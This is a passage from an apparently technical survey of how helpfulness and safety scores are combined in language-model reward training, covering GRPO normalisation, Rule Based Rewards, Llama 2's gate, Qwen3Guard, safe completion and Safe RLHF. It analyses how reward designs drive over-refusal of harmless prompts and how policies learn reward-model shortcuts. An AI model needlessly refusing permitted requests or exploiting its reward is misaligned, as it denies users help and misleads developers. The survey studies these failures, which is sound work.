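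A shared denominator also causes a problem when the two scores conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposing rewards can cancel until the denominator is close to zero, which turns noise into large advantages. This can happen in the cleaning-products example if a group consists of two harmful answers and two refusals. At ν = 7.9 the harmful answers score 0.05 points higher, and at ν = 8 the refusals score 0.04 points higher. GRPO turns either gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny change in ν reverses the update.

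Normalising the two scores separately avoids this reversal, but it loses the fixed exchange rate between preference and risk because it discards the size of the difference in risk. In the same group, the harmful answers get +1 for preference and −1 for risk, which cancel when the weights are equal. If risk has the larger weight, the refusals score higher, by the same margin whether the harmful answers have p = 0.9 or p = 0.03.

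This is a serious drawback for a guard, which should give nearly identical low scores to every answer to a harmless question. Four responses with p of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 receive the same risk advantages as four with 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If refusals get slightly lower p than good answers, the risk advantages will push the policy towards refusing harmless questions as strongly as if the differences in risk were large.

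*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs* uses a small constant in the denominator to stabilize a reward that hardly varies. The constant has to be large enough to matter, because one that only prevents division by zero would leave the advantages of the four safe responses as they were. Adding 0.05 to the standard deviation of p reduces the largest advantage among the safe responses from 1.34 to 0.03 and leaves the largest among the risky ones at 1.17.

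Normalisation doesn't make the weights reliable controls either. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct mathematics and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens, the second of which is much easier to learn. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and the rate clearly rose only at 0.25. Refusing is also easy to learn, so a developer might see something similar when lowering the weight on risk, but these experiments did not include a safety score. *SAW* (2026) found that a reward's influence can also change during a run. In tool-calling training with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards pull the same policy in different directions.

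Ichihara and colleagues say equal weights can be wrong when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style. A weight still has to be chosen after any normalisation.

Another remedy changes the formula by using the logarithm of the probability that a response is good as the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the goal of training, which is a policy that writes the responses the starting model would write, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, that policy multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good. RLHF multiplies the starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β. With β = 1, the two agree if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good. Other values of β strengthen or weaken the same adjustment.

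A preference model doesn't give that probability directly, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

$$u = \log \sigma(h - h_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference score has to come from the same prompt, because the zero point of h can differ from one prompt to the next.

The transformed reward flattens out once a response is clearly better than the reference. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with β = 1 favours the second by an extra factor of 10, though few people would notice the difference. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01. The policy therefore gains more by improving bad answers than by pushing good ones into regions where the reward model is probably unreliable.

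Wang and colleagues combine two properties by adding their transformed scores. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum is the log-probability that a response is good in both respects, provided that the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. For example, a response that is good with probability 0.9 on each property has the same raw-score sum as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response has the higher transformed sum.

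When the second score is a classifier's p, the probability of being harmless is 1 − p and the same reasoning gives

$$r = \log \sigma(h - h_{\text{ref}}) + \log(1 - p).$$

This formula can select the partial answer, which the linear formula could not do at any value of ν. With a reference score of 5 and the mistaken p = 0.6, the probability of being both good and harmless is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the partial answer, 0.10 for the harmful answer and 0.02 for the refusal. The partial answer ranks first for any reference score between about 1.4 and 6.3, the harmful answer above that range and the refusal below it. The developer therefore still has to choose how to trade the scores off. Calibration near p = 1 also matters more here, because raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the reward by another 2.3 points, compared with 0.009ν in the linear formula.

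Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced more wins than the raw sum at the same distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, where there was little over-optimisation, they attribute the advantage to the transformation favouring balanced responses. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

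In separate runs on each property, the policy also learned shortcuts from the raw rewards, such as formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. The transformation reduced both. The method needed both of its steps, since subtracting a reference alone changed nothing and taking logarithms alone made results worse. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors, but in the single-property runs its results agreed with those of a separate language model prompted to compare the answers.

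### Fitting the weights to comparisons

Developers often choose ν by training a policy at each of several weights and comparing the results. Safe RLHF's experiments included seven fixed weights, and Meta has compared weights by how users reacted. A cheaper way is to rank some responses in advance and look for a weight that reproduces the ranking. For each pair in which $y_a$ should beat $y_b$, a hinge loss charges

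$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + r(x,y_b) - r(x,y_a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

In the cleaning-products example, the partial answer should rank above the refusal, and the refusal above the harmful answer. With the correct p = 0.2, every ν from 9.1 to 16.7 gives zero loss. With the mistaken p = 0.6, the loss over all three pairs is smallest at ν = 9.1, where the refusal has the highest reward. If the developer omits the pair comparing the refusal with the harmful answer, the best fit is ν = 5.2, and the harmful answer has the highest reward. Fitting finds the weight with the smallest loss on the pairs it receives, but it can't produce a ranking that no weight allows.

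Adding another feature to the reward can rank the three responses correctly despite the mistaken p. Suppose the reward also subtracts 9 points for refusing a question that deserves an answer. At ν = 20, the partial answer then scores −7.0, the refusal −8.4 and the harmful answer −10.0.

### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards apply this idea with about twenty features, many of which describe how a response refuses. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to give a model the kind of detailed instructions that human annotators receive, without relabelling data each time the policy changed.

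The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each kind of request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but declines to give methods. The third type is to comply, which is right for ordinary questions and for borderline requests, such as classifying or translating a hateful text.

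The rules consist of 21 propositions that are each true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, judges the user or contains disallowed content. For each proposition, a language model reads the prompt, the response and a few examples, and the probability it assigns to the word "yes" becomes the grade. The same proposition can count for or against a response depending on its type. Full compliance, for example, is desirable in an ordinary answer but unacceptable in a hard refusal, which requires an apology.

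From these grades, Mu and colleagues also calculate the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. The grades and class probabilities together are the features φ, of which there are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward is

$$R = h + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

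Here h comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, this model did not separate ideal refusals from bad ones or even from disallowed content.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with random flaws such as a judgemental tone, and a response with the disallowed content. The rules determine how the four should rank, and minimizing the hinge loss adjusts the weights until the total reward ranks them that way. Because h is part of the total during fitting, the weights suit the scale of that reward model, so a developer who replaces the reward model has to fit them again. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and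 about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

The researchers used only 518 human-labelled responses to improve the grader's instructions. The grader had to be large. Average accuracy on the propositions was 93.6% for a model of about GPT-4's size and 74.8% for one trained with around 0.5% of its computing power. On prompts that deserve an answer, the total reward was higher for a worse response than for the ideal one in 1.5% of comparisons with the largest grader and in 33% with the smallest.

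The main experiment compared three policies, all trained with PPO. One learned from helpfulness data alone, another from helpfulness data and human safety comparisons, and the third from the helpfulness reward model plus the rule reward. Researchers from the team judged the responses blind. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The last column gives the share of responses to unsafe prompts from real users that Llama Guard 2 rated safe.

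| Training | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1 | Safe by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rule reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The rule reward kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the over-refusal. Its F1 advantage over the human-data policy is well outside the standard errors, which are about one point. Its advantage over the helpfulness-only policy is not well outside them, but F1 somewhat understates the benefit of the rules, since the helpfulness-only policy produced far more unsafe text on the harder prompts. The policy with human safety data remained the safest of the three.

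The first version of that baseline, trained on the human data, refused every safe prompt in the test set. Annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored refusing a harmless request almost as highly as answering it. Mu and colleagues added refusals as low-ranked examples and trained again, and the table shows the corrected version. A better-balanced set of human comparisons might have closed more of the gap. The rule reward doesn't need this balancing because it directly penalises unnecessary refusals.

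Further runs with a medium-sized policy separate the contributions of the two scores. Training on the rule reward alone for the safety prompts, without h, slightly increased over-refusal. Adding the rule reward to the over-cautious reward model trained on the human data reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

The researchers also set weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and tried them once as they were and once multiplied by ten. In the table of results two column headings appear to be swapped; read in the order that the paper's text implies, the figures are:

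| Weights | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, ×1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, ×10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Multiplying the weights by ten raised safety by 2.4 points and over-refusal by 2.6 points, and it had a much larger effect on style. The fitted weights gave the fewest unnecessary refusals and the most disallowed content of the three. The target ranking orders responses but doesn't measure how much worse disallowed content is than a needless refusal, so a developer who cares more about one of these errors still has to adjust the weights to reflect that. The fit also uses synthetic responses produced before training, so the weights may rank the policy's later responses badly.

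### Weighting rules by their entropy

A developer with many safety rules but no ranked responses might weight each rule by how reliable it seems. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took ten rules from a pool of 100 produced by Li's earlier work on data-adaptive rules. They had Llama 3 70B rate both responses in about 70,000 human safety comparisons on each rule. For each rule, they measured how often the human-preferred response got the higher rating and how spread out the ratings were. They measured spread with entropy, which is zero when a rule always gives the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common.

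Rules with higher entropy agreed with people less often. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons, −0.96 on those from PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two together. ENCORE therefore gives rule k, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

The penalty is fairly mild at this setting. If there are ten possible ratings, a rule that uses each one equally often gets about a third of the weight of a rule that always gives the same rating.

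A rule that always gives the same rating has the lowest possible entropy and so gets the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish any two responses. A rule could also spread its ratings evenly, which gives it high entropy, and still order every pair correctly. Li and colleagues offer a proof that high-entropy rules end up with almost no weight when a developer learns the weights from comparisons. But the proof assumes that such rules don't rate better responses above worse ones, which high entropy alone doesn't imply. The case for the method therefore rests on the observed correlation, which comes from ten rules and two datasets.

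They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the ten ratings and tested several ways of combining them on RewardBench's safety section:

| Weighting | Safety overall | Prompts that deserve an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 65.3% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 70.4% |
| Learned by a small network | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 72.4% |

Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one of the five test sets, which contains questions a model should decline. Accuracy on that set was 91.9% with ENCORE and 79.4% with equal weights. On prompts that a model should answer, all four combinations did far worse than GPT-4o as a judge, which scored 95.6%. With a second starting model, ENCORE reached 83.1% overall, compared with 77.7% for equal weights. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards. ENCORE only combines rules into a single safety score, so a developer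 who wants to add that score to h still has to choose ν.

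## Gates, products and prompt-dependent rewards

Some developers avoid choosing ν by using a gate, which switches the reward formula when the risk score crosses a threshold. Others multiply the two scores instead of adding them, or choose which score to use based on the type of prompt. Each method still sets a trade-off between preference and risk, but the trade-off depends on thresholds, constants and the make-up of the training data, so it is harder to find and change.

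To compare the rules, this table repeats the invented scores from the cleaning-products question, with h divided by 10 for rules that need a scale from 0 to 1. In the false alarm case, the classifier wrongly gives the partial answer p = 0.60, and no fixed weight can make that answer win.

| Response | h | h/10 | p | Safety score, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with steps for making a toxic gas | 8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
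| Partial answer | 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Partial answer, false alarm | 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

### Llama 2's gate

Meta's rule for Llama 2 combines a gate with a prompt tag. Touvron and colleagues tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. With s for the safety score and h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, each response earns

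$$R_c = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag, or if } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two more steps turn this into the training reward. The logit function, $\log \frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, undoes the logistic function, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Whitening then standardises the result, which Touvron and colleagues found important for stable training and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

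The tag decides which response wins. The numbers here are the rewards after the logit and before whitening:

| Response | Tagged prompt | Untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Partial answer | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Partial answer, false alarm | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 3.89 | −2.20 |

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect on the reward. If the safety model rates refusals even slightly higher than careful answers, the refusal scores higher than the partial answer. This happens even when the classifier scores both correctly, and it would happen even if people found the partial answer perfect.

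It is less clear how often this produces a policy that refuses everything. In one experiment in *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), researchers trained several models on a guard's feedback alone. The smallest ended up refusing almost everything, which the researchers attributed to its limited capacity. The larger ones became more helpful on harmless prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and less helpful only on plainly harmful prompts.

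On an untagged prompt the partial answer wins, and the false alarm makes no difference because a safety score of 0.40 is still well above the threshold. Under a gate, errors in the risk score have no effect unless they move it across the threshold, but real risk also has no effect if the safety score stays above the threshold. The explanation of Ponzi schemes that Meta's models scored at 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety would get 0.98 on an untagged prompt (3.89 after the logit) and 0.21 on a tagged one (−1.32). The threshold catches only 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's test set, and the safety score is used for the rest only if their prompts are tagged.

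The rule also compares two scores that don't share a scale. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10, so the response that is very probably harmful gets the higher reward. This can only happen when the safe response's helpfulness score is below 0.15. Meta's published example of a refusal scored 0.20, so such cases may have been rare.

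The formula has no ν, but the share of tagged prompts, the threshold and the spread of the scores play the same role. The spread matters because the whitening applies to both kinds of score together. If the safety model is more confident than the helpfulness model, its logits will vary more, and tagged prompts will produce larger updates than untagged ones.

### Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a gate with an extra branch for refusals. The guard labels the model's reasoning and its final answer, and also reports whether the answer is a refusal. A separate preference model, WorldPM, supplies the helpfulness score h. The reward is

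$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the guard flags any response with p above 0.5. When it scores the partial answer correctly, the full answer gets −10, the refusal gets −5, and the partial answer has the highest reward, its ordinary 5. With the false alarm, the partial answer falls to −10 and the refusal has the highest reward at −5.

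The Qwen team trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also normalises rewards within each group of responses. If a group consists of these three responses, the correct scores give the partial answer an advantage of +1.34, the refusal −0.27 and the full answer −1.07. With the false alarm, the refusal gets +1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. A single wrong label therefore makes training strongly encourage refusing instead of mildly discouraging it. The partial answer is also penalised as much as the full answer, a recipe for toxic gas, because the gate gives every response labelled unsafe a reward of −10 unless its helpfulness score is lower.

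A guard rarely makes the same mistake every time, so the average reward is more informative than the result of one wrong label. If the guard wrongly flags a fraction f of partial answers like this one, their average reward is 5 − 15f, which is better than a refusal's −5 as long as f is below two-thirds. If refusals kept their ordinary score of 1, the limit would be 27%, so the penalty for refusing makes the rule much more tolerant of false alarms.

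In exchange for that tolerance, it is more exposed to harm that the guard misses. Suppose the guard catches a fraction c of harmful answers like the full one. Their average reward is then 8 − 18c, which is higher than the reward for refusing until c reaches 72%. Without the penalty for refusing, refusal would become the better choice at 39%. These thresholds depend on the invented scores and on raw rewards. Normalising within groups would move them, but a larger penalty for refusing should still mean that the guard has to catch more harm.

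The penalty for refusing also applies when refusing might seem right. All the training prompts came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a public dataset of direct and disguised harmful requests. The rule therefore pushes the policy to answer harmful requests with something safe and useful instead of just declining. It kept refusals rare in training, whereas a reward based on the guard's verdict alone led the policy to refuse nearly everything.

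A developer copying the rule would have to decide how to treat controversial content. The guard-only reward explicitly counts it as not safe. The hybrid formula checks only whether content is unsafe, so on a literal reading a controversial answer keeps its full helpfulness score. That would make the hybrid rule more permissive for a reason unrelated to its penalties.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

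OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile that decision was, using two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering problem but refused when it asked openly how to light the charge from a distance.

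Their alternative, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives each response a safety score s from 0 to 1 and another gives it a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe but useless answer also earns little.

With s = 1 − p, the partial answer earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, the refusal earns 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the full answer earns 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The false alarm cuts the partial answer's reward to 0.20, which is still more than twice that of either alternative. Responses with equal products lie on a curve instead of a straight line, so a product can select a compromise inside the convex hull.

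The product has no fixed price for risk. For a small change, the number of preference points that one unit of risk costs is

$$\nu_{\text{local}} = \frac{h}{1-p}.$$

On the ten-point scale, that is about 1 for the refusal, 6 for the correctly scored partial answer and 80 for the full answer. Risk lowers the reward most when a response is both attractive and dangerous, which seems sensible, but these numbers follow from where the helpfulness scale has its zero, not from a choice by the developer.

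Adding the same number of points to every h doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the responses, but it can change how a product ranks them, so a product needs a scale with a meaningful zero. In the false-alarm example, adding 1.8 points to all three scores on the ten-point scale is enough to make the refusal win. Subtracting a little more than 4 makes the full answer win, although the refusal's score is then negative. Doubling every h doesn't change the ranking by product, but it halves the effect of a given ν in a weighted sum, which therefore needs a scale with a meaningful unit.

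Multiplying a safety score s by an ordinary preference score h is risky because h has no natural zero and may often be negative. If h = −2, a response with s = 1 earns −2 and one with s = 0.1 earns −0.2, so the more dangerous response gets the higher reward. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem because their helpfulness score can't go below zero.

The two scores in safe completion also mean something different from h and p in the rest of this comparison. OpenAI's s measures how serious a violation is. Intermediate values represent borderline or minor violations, so the reward can penalize mild harm less than severe harm.

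A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. In the cleaning-products example, suppose the refusal also explains the danger and says where to find the safety labels, and that this raises its helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.4. Its product becomes 0.39, almost equal to that of the correctly scored partial answer and well above that of the falsely flagged one. When the partial answer is falsely flagged, any refusal with a helpfulness score above about 0.20 has a higher product. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on how generously the grader scores polite refusals.

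Both of OpenAI's reward models take only the prompt and the final answer as input, while Qwen3Guard's rule also penalises unsafe reasoning. The product of OpenAI's two scores therefore doesn't directly penalise harmful detail in the reasoning, which matters if anyone other than the developer can read it.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples in which it answers directly, gives a high-level answer without operational details, or refuses and suggests something else. This probably helps the product reward work, because if every response in a group were a severe violation, all the rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that group.

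To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. Each version wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded them. Safe completion made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think the additional failures were less serious.

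Among the safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the grading scheme. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives score 3, and safe completion trains models to give such advice and alternatives.

The human evaluation is better evidence on this point, because the reviewers used their own judgement without OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion answers.

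Failures also became less serious in OpenAI's released products. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These models differ in many other ways, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

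None of this evidence isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. The controlled experiment changed both the supervised examples and the reward, and it compared safe completion with refusal training, not with a weighted sum of the same scores. It gives good support for judging outputs by severity and rewarding useful refusals, but the case for multiplication rests mainly on the arithmetic.

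### Rewards that depend on the type of prompt

Llama 2 used a tag to choose the score for some prompts and kept a gate for the rest. Several later recipes drop the gate and choose the score by prompt type alone, using a safety score for responses to harmful prompts and a helpfulness score for responses to other prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of this kind for DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. Each general query belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the answers. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own.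 Mathematics, code and logic problems had their own rule-based rewards, and all prompts had an added reward for reasoning in the right language.

The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. The team added general prompts with preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The final stage raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of how much users might like its answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. Guo and colleagues describe the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and say it improves when an external risk-control system filters conversations.

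*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a smaller recipe that uses 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward is one minus the average of two risk scores, from OpenAI's moderation service and from StrongREJECT, a judge designed to evaluate jailbreaks. On harmless prompts, the reward is the output of an off-the-shelf preference model, passed through the logistic function. The researchers kept both rewards between 0 and 1 so that neither signal would become irrelevant.

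*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the model gets a higher reward if it recognises the harmful intent early in its reasoning, and no credit for recognition if it never does so. On harmless prompts, a model built to judge refusals provides the score. This directly discourages needless refusals, but avoiding them is a narrower goal than being helpful.

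**The prompt mix as a weight.** If the policy can always tell which type of prompt it has, it can learn to be safe on one type and helpful on the other, and the proportions matter little. The difficulty comes with prompts that look alike. Suppose that a fraction t of the questions about mixing cleaning products count as harmful and the rest as harmless, and that nothing in their wording separates them. A response then earns on average

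$$t\,(1-p) + (1-t)\,\frac{h}{10}.$$

Multiplying by 10/(1 − t) and dropping a constant gives the weighted sum h − νp, with

$$\nu = \frac{10\,t}{1-t}.$$

So the rule has the same strengths and weaknesses as a weighted sum on these prompts. The partial answer wins if t is between 0.30 and 0.69. The full answer wins below that range, and the refusal wins above it. With the false alarm, the partial answer doesn't win at any t. Doubling the number of harmful prompts in the training set adds coverage, but it also raises the penalty for risk on every question that resembles those prompts, which a developer may not realize.

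DeepSeek trained with GRPO, whose normalisation mostly cancels the scales of the two reward models. A model's scale still matters relative to anything added to the same reward, such as the language bonus. Otherwise, each model's influence depends on the number of prompts of its type and how many of them produce responses with different scores.

The second number changes during training. If each response to a harmful prompt has a 90% chance of passing a yes/no safety check, independently of the others, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one failure. At 99%, that chance drops to 8%. Groups in which every response passes give the algorithm nothing to compare, so safety prompts lose about seven-eighths of their influence as the policy improves, even though their share of the data stays the same. The Qwen team addressed this problem at the start of training by discarding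 every prompt for which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 samples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the non-reasoning mode.

The choice of prompts can matter even with only one score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, scores its preference stage with a single public reward model and a length penalty, which stayed the same across prompt sets. Training on unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding. A more varied set of prompts was hard for the reward model to score, and scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.

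If a prompt has the wrong tag, the reward uses the wrong score. If the cleaning-products question is tagged harmful, only safety counts and the refusal gets the highest reward, 0.98. If a dangerous request is tagged harmless, only helpfulness counts and the full answer gets the highest reward, 0.8. The second error is probably worse, because nothing in the reward then discourages harm. Llama 2's threshold of 0.15 gave some protection against this error, which a rule based only on prompt type lacks.

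Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, give a rough idea of how common such errors are. They collected about 163,000 queries from public datasets, most of them safety-related, relabelled them with a language model, and checked the results against two guards. About 3% of the original labels appeared to be wrong. Errors at that rate would change t too little to matter if they were spread evenly, but they are more likely to be concentrated on borderline prompts, where a few of them can decide which response wins.

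Their own system uses four levels of harm instead of two. It trains a guard that labels and rewrites a user's query before another model answers it. For the two harmless levels, the usefulness reward measures how well the answer serves the original query. For borderline harmful queries, half of the reward depends on the original query and half on the rewritten version, which makes the change in reward between query types less abrupt. For completely harmful queries, the reward is zero. Because the system trains a guard rather than a chat model, it doesn't show how a chat model would respond to the same scheme.

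Another compromise is to keep both scores on every prompt but vary their sizes by prompt type. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that can look up written safety rules while they reason. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, which sounds alarming but is harmless, a safe answer earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0. Faulty lookups lower the total, which falls to zero if the model invents a rule it never looked up.

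If the cleaning-products question is tagged as sensitive, the partial answer gets a reward of 1.5, the full answer 1.0 and the refusal 0.5. The false alarm lowers the partial answer's reward to 1.0, which still beats the refusal but only ties with the full answer. If the question is tagged as harmful, the partial answer and the refusal tie at 1.5 and the full answer gets nothing. The dangerous case is again a harmful prompt with the wrong tag, because the rule as written would then give an unsafe answer that complies twice the reward of a refusal.

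This doesn't seem to have done much harm in the experiments. For an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised average safety from 97.2% to 99.0% and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.0% to 4.3%. But Qwen3Guard supplied the main rewards and also graded the tests, so the policy may have learned to score well with that guard in particular. The researchers also changed how the algorithm weights responses that look up rules, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to the reward alone.

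**What developers disclose.** Published recipes usually give enough detail to reconstruct the reward formula, but the effective weight on safety also depends on how many prompts of each type the policy is trained on. DeepSeek's figures of 66,000 pairs and 106,000 prompts describe the data used to train its reward models, not that mix of prompts. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team clarified its account of training data and safety in response to peer reviewers.

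Models' results are easier to compare than their training methods if developers report both kinds of error, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. Reflection AI counts a redirection as a success. This suits a reward that values safe alternatives, which a simple refusal rate would measure less well.

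Each rule in this table has settings that do the work of ν:

| Rule | What sets the price of risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's gate | The share of tagged prompts, the 0.15 threshold and the spread of each score | Refusals win on tagged prompts; on untagged ones, harm that scores above 0.15 costs nothing |
| Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward | The distances between −10, −5 and ordinary helpfulness scores | Frequent false alarms make refusing the best choice; frequent misses make harmful answers better than refusing |
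| Product of helpfulness and safety | The zero of the helpfulness scale, including the marks for a good refusal | A zero set too low favours refusing; negative helpfulness scores make harm pay |
| Reward chosen by prompt type | The share of each type, and how often the responses to a prompt differ in score | A wrong tag removes the score that the prompt needed |
| Both scores, sized by prompt type | The points for safety and compliance on each type | On a harmful prompt tagged as sensitive, unsafe compliance earns more than refusing |

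## Setting a limit on harm and letting the weight adjust

A developer who picks ν fixes the weight on risk before training and finds out afterward how much harm the policy does. In Safe RLHF, the developer instead sets a limit on average harm, and training raises or lowers the weight until the policy meets that limit. The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ.

### How the multiplier moves

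Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have allowed no response with a cost above zero, the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every response that a policy might write, so they limited the average cost instead. With ℓ for the limit, and leaving out the KL penalty, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \ell.$$

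Lagrange's method moves the limit into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \ell\big).$$

If the average cost is above the limit, a larger λ makes this expression smaller, so the minimisation pushes λ up. If the average is below the limit, it pushes λ down towards zero. Training alternates between the two parts. It updates the policy using the current λ, then updates λ using a moving average of recent costs, $\bar{C}$:

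$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\big(\alpha \, \lambda_k (\bar{C}_k - \ell)\big).$$

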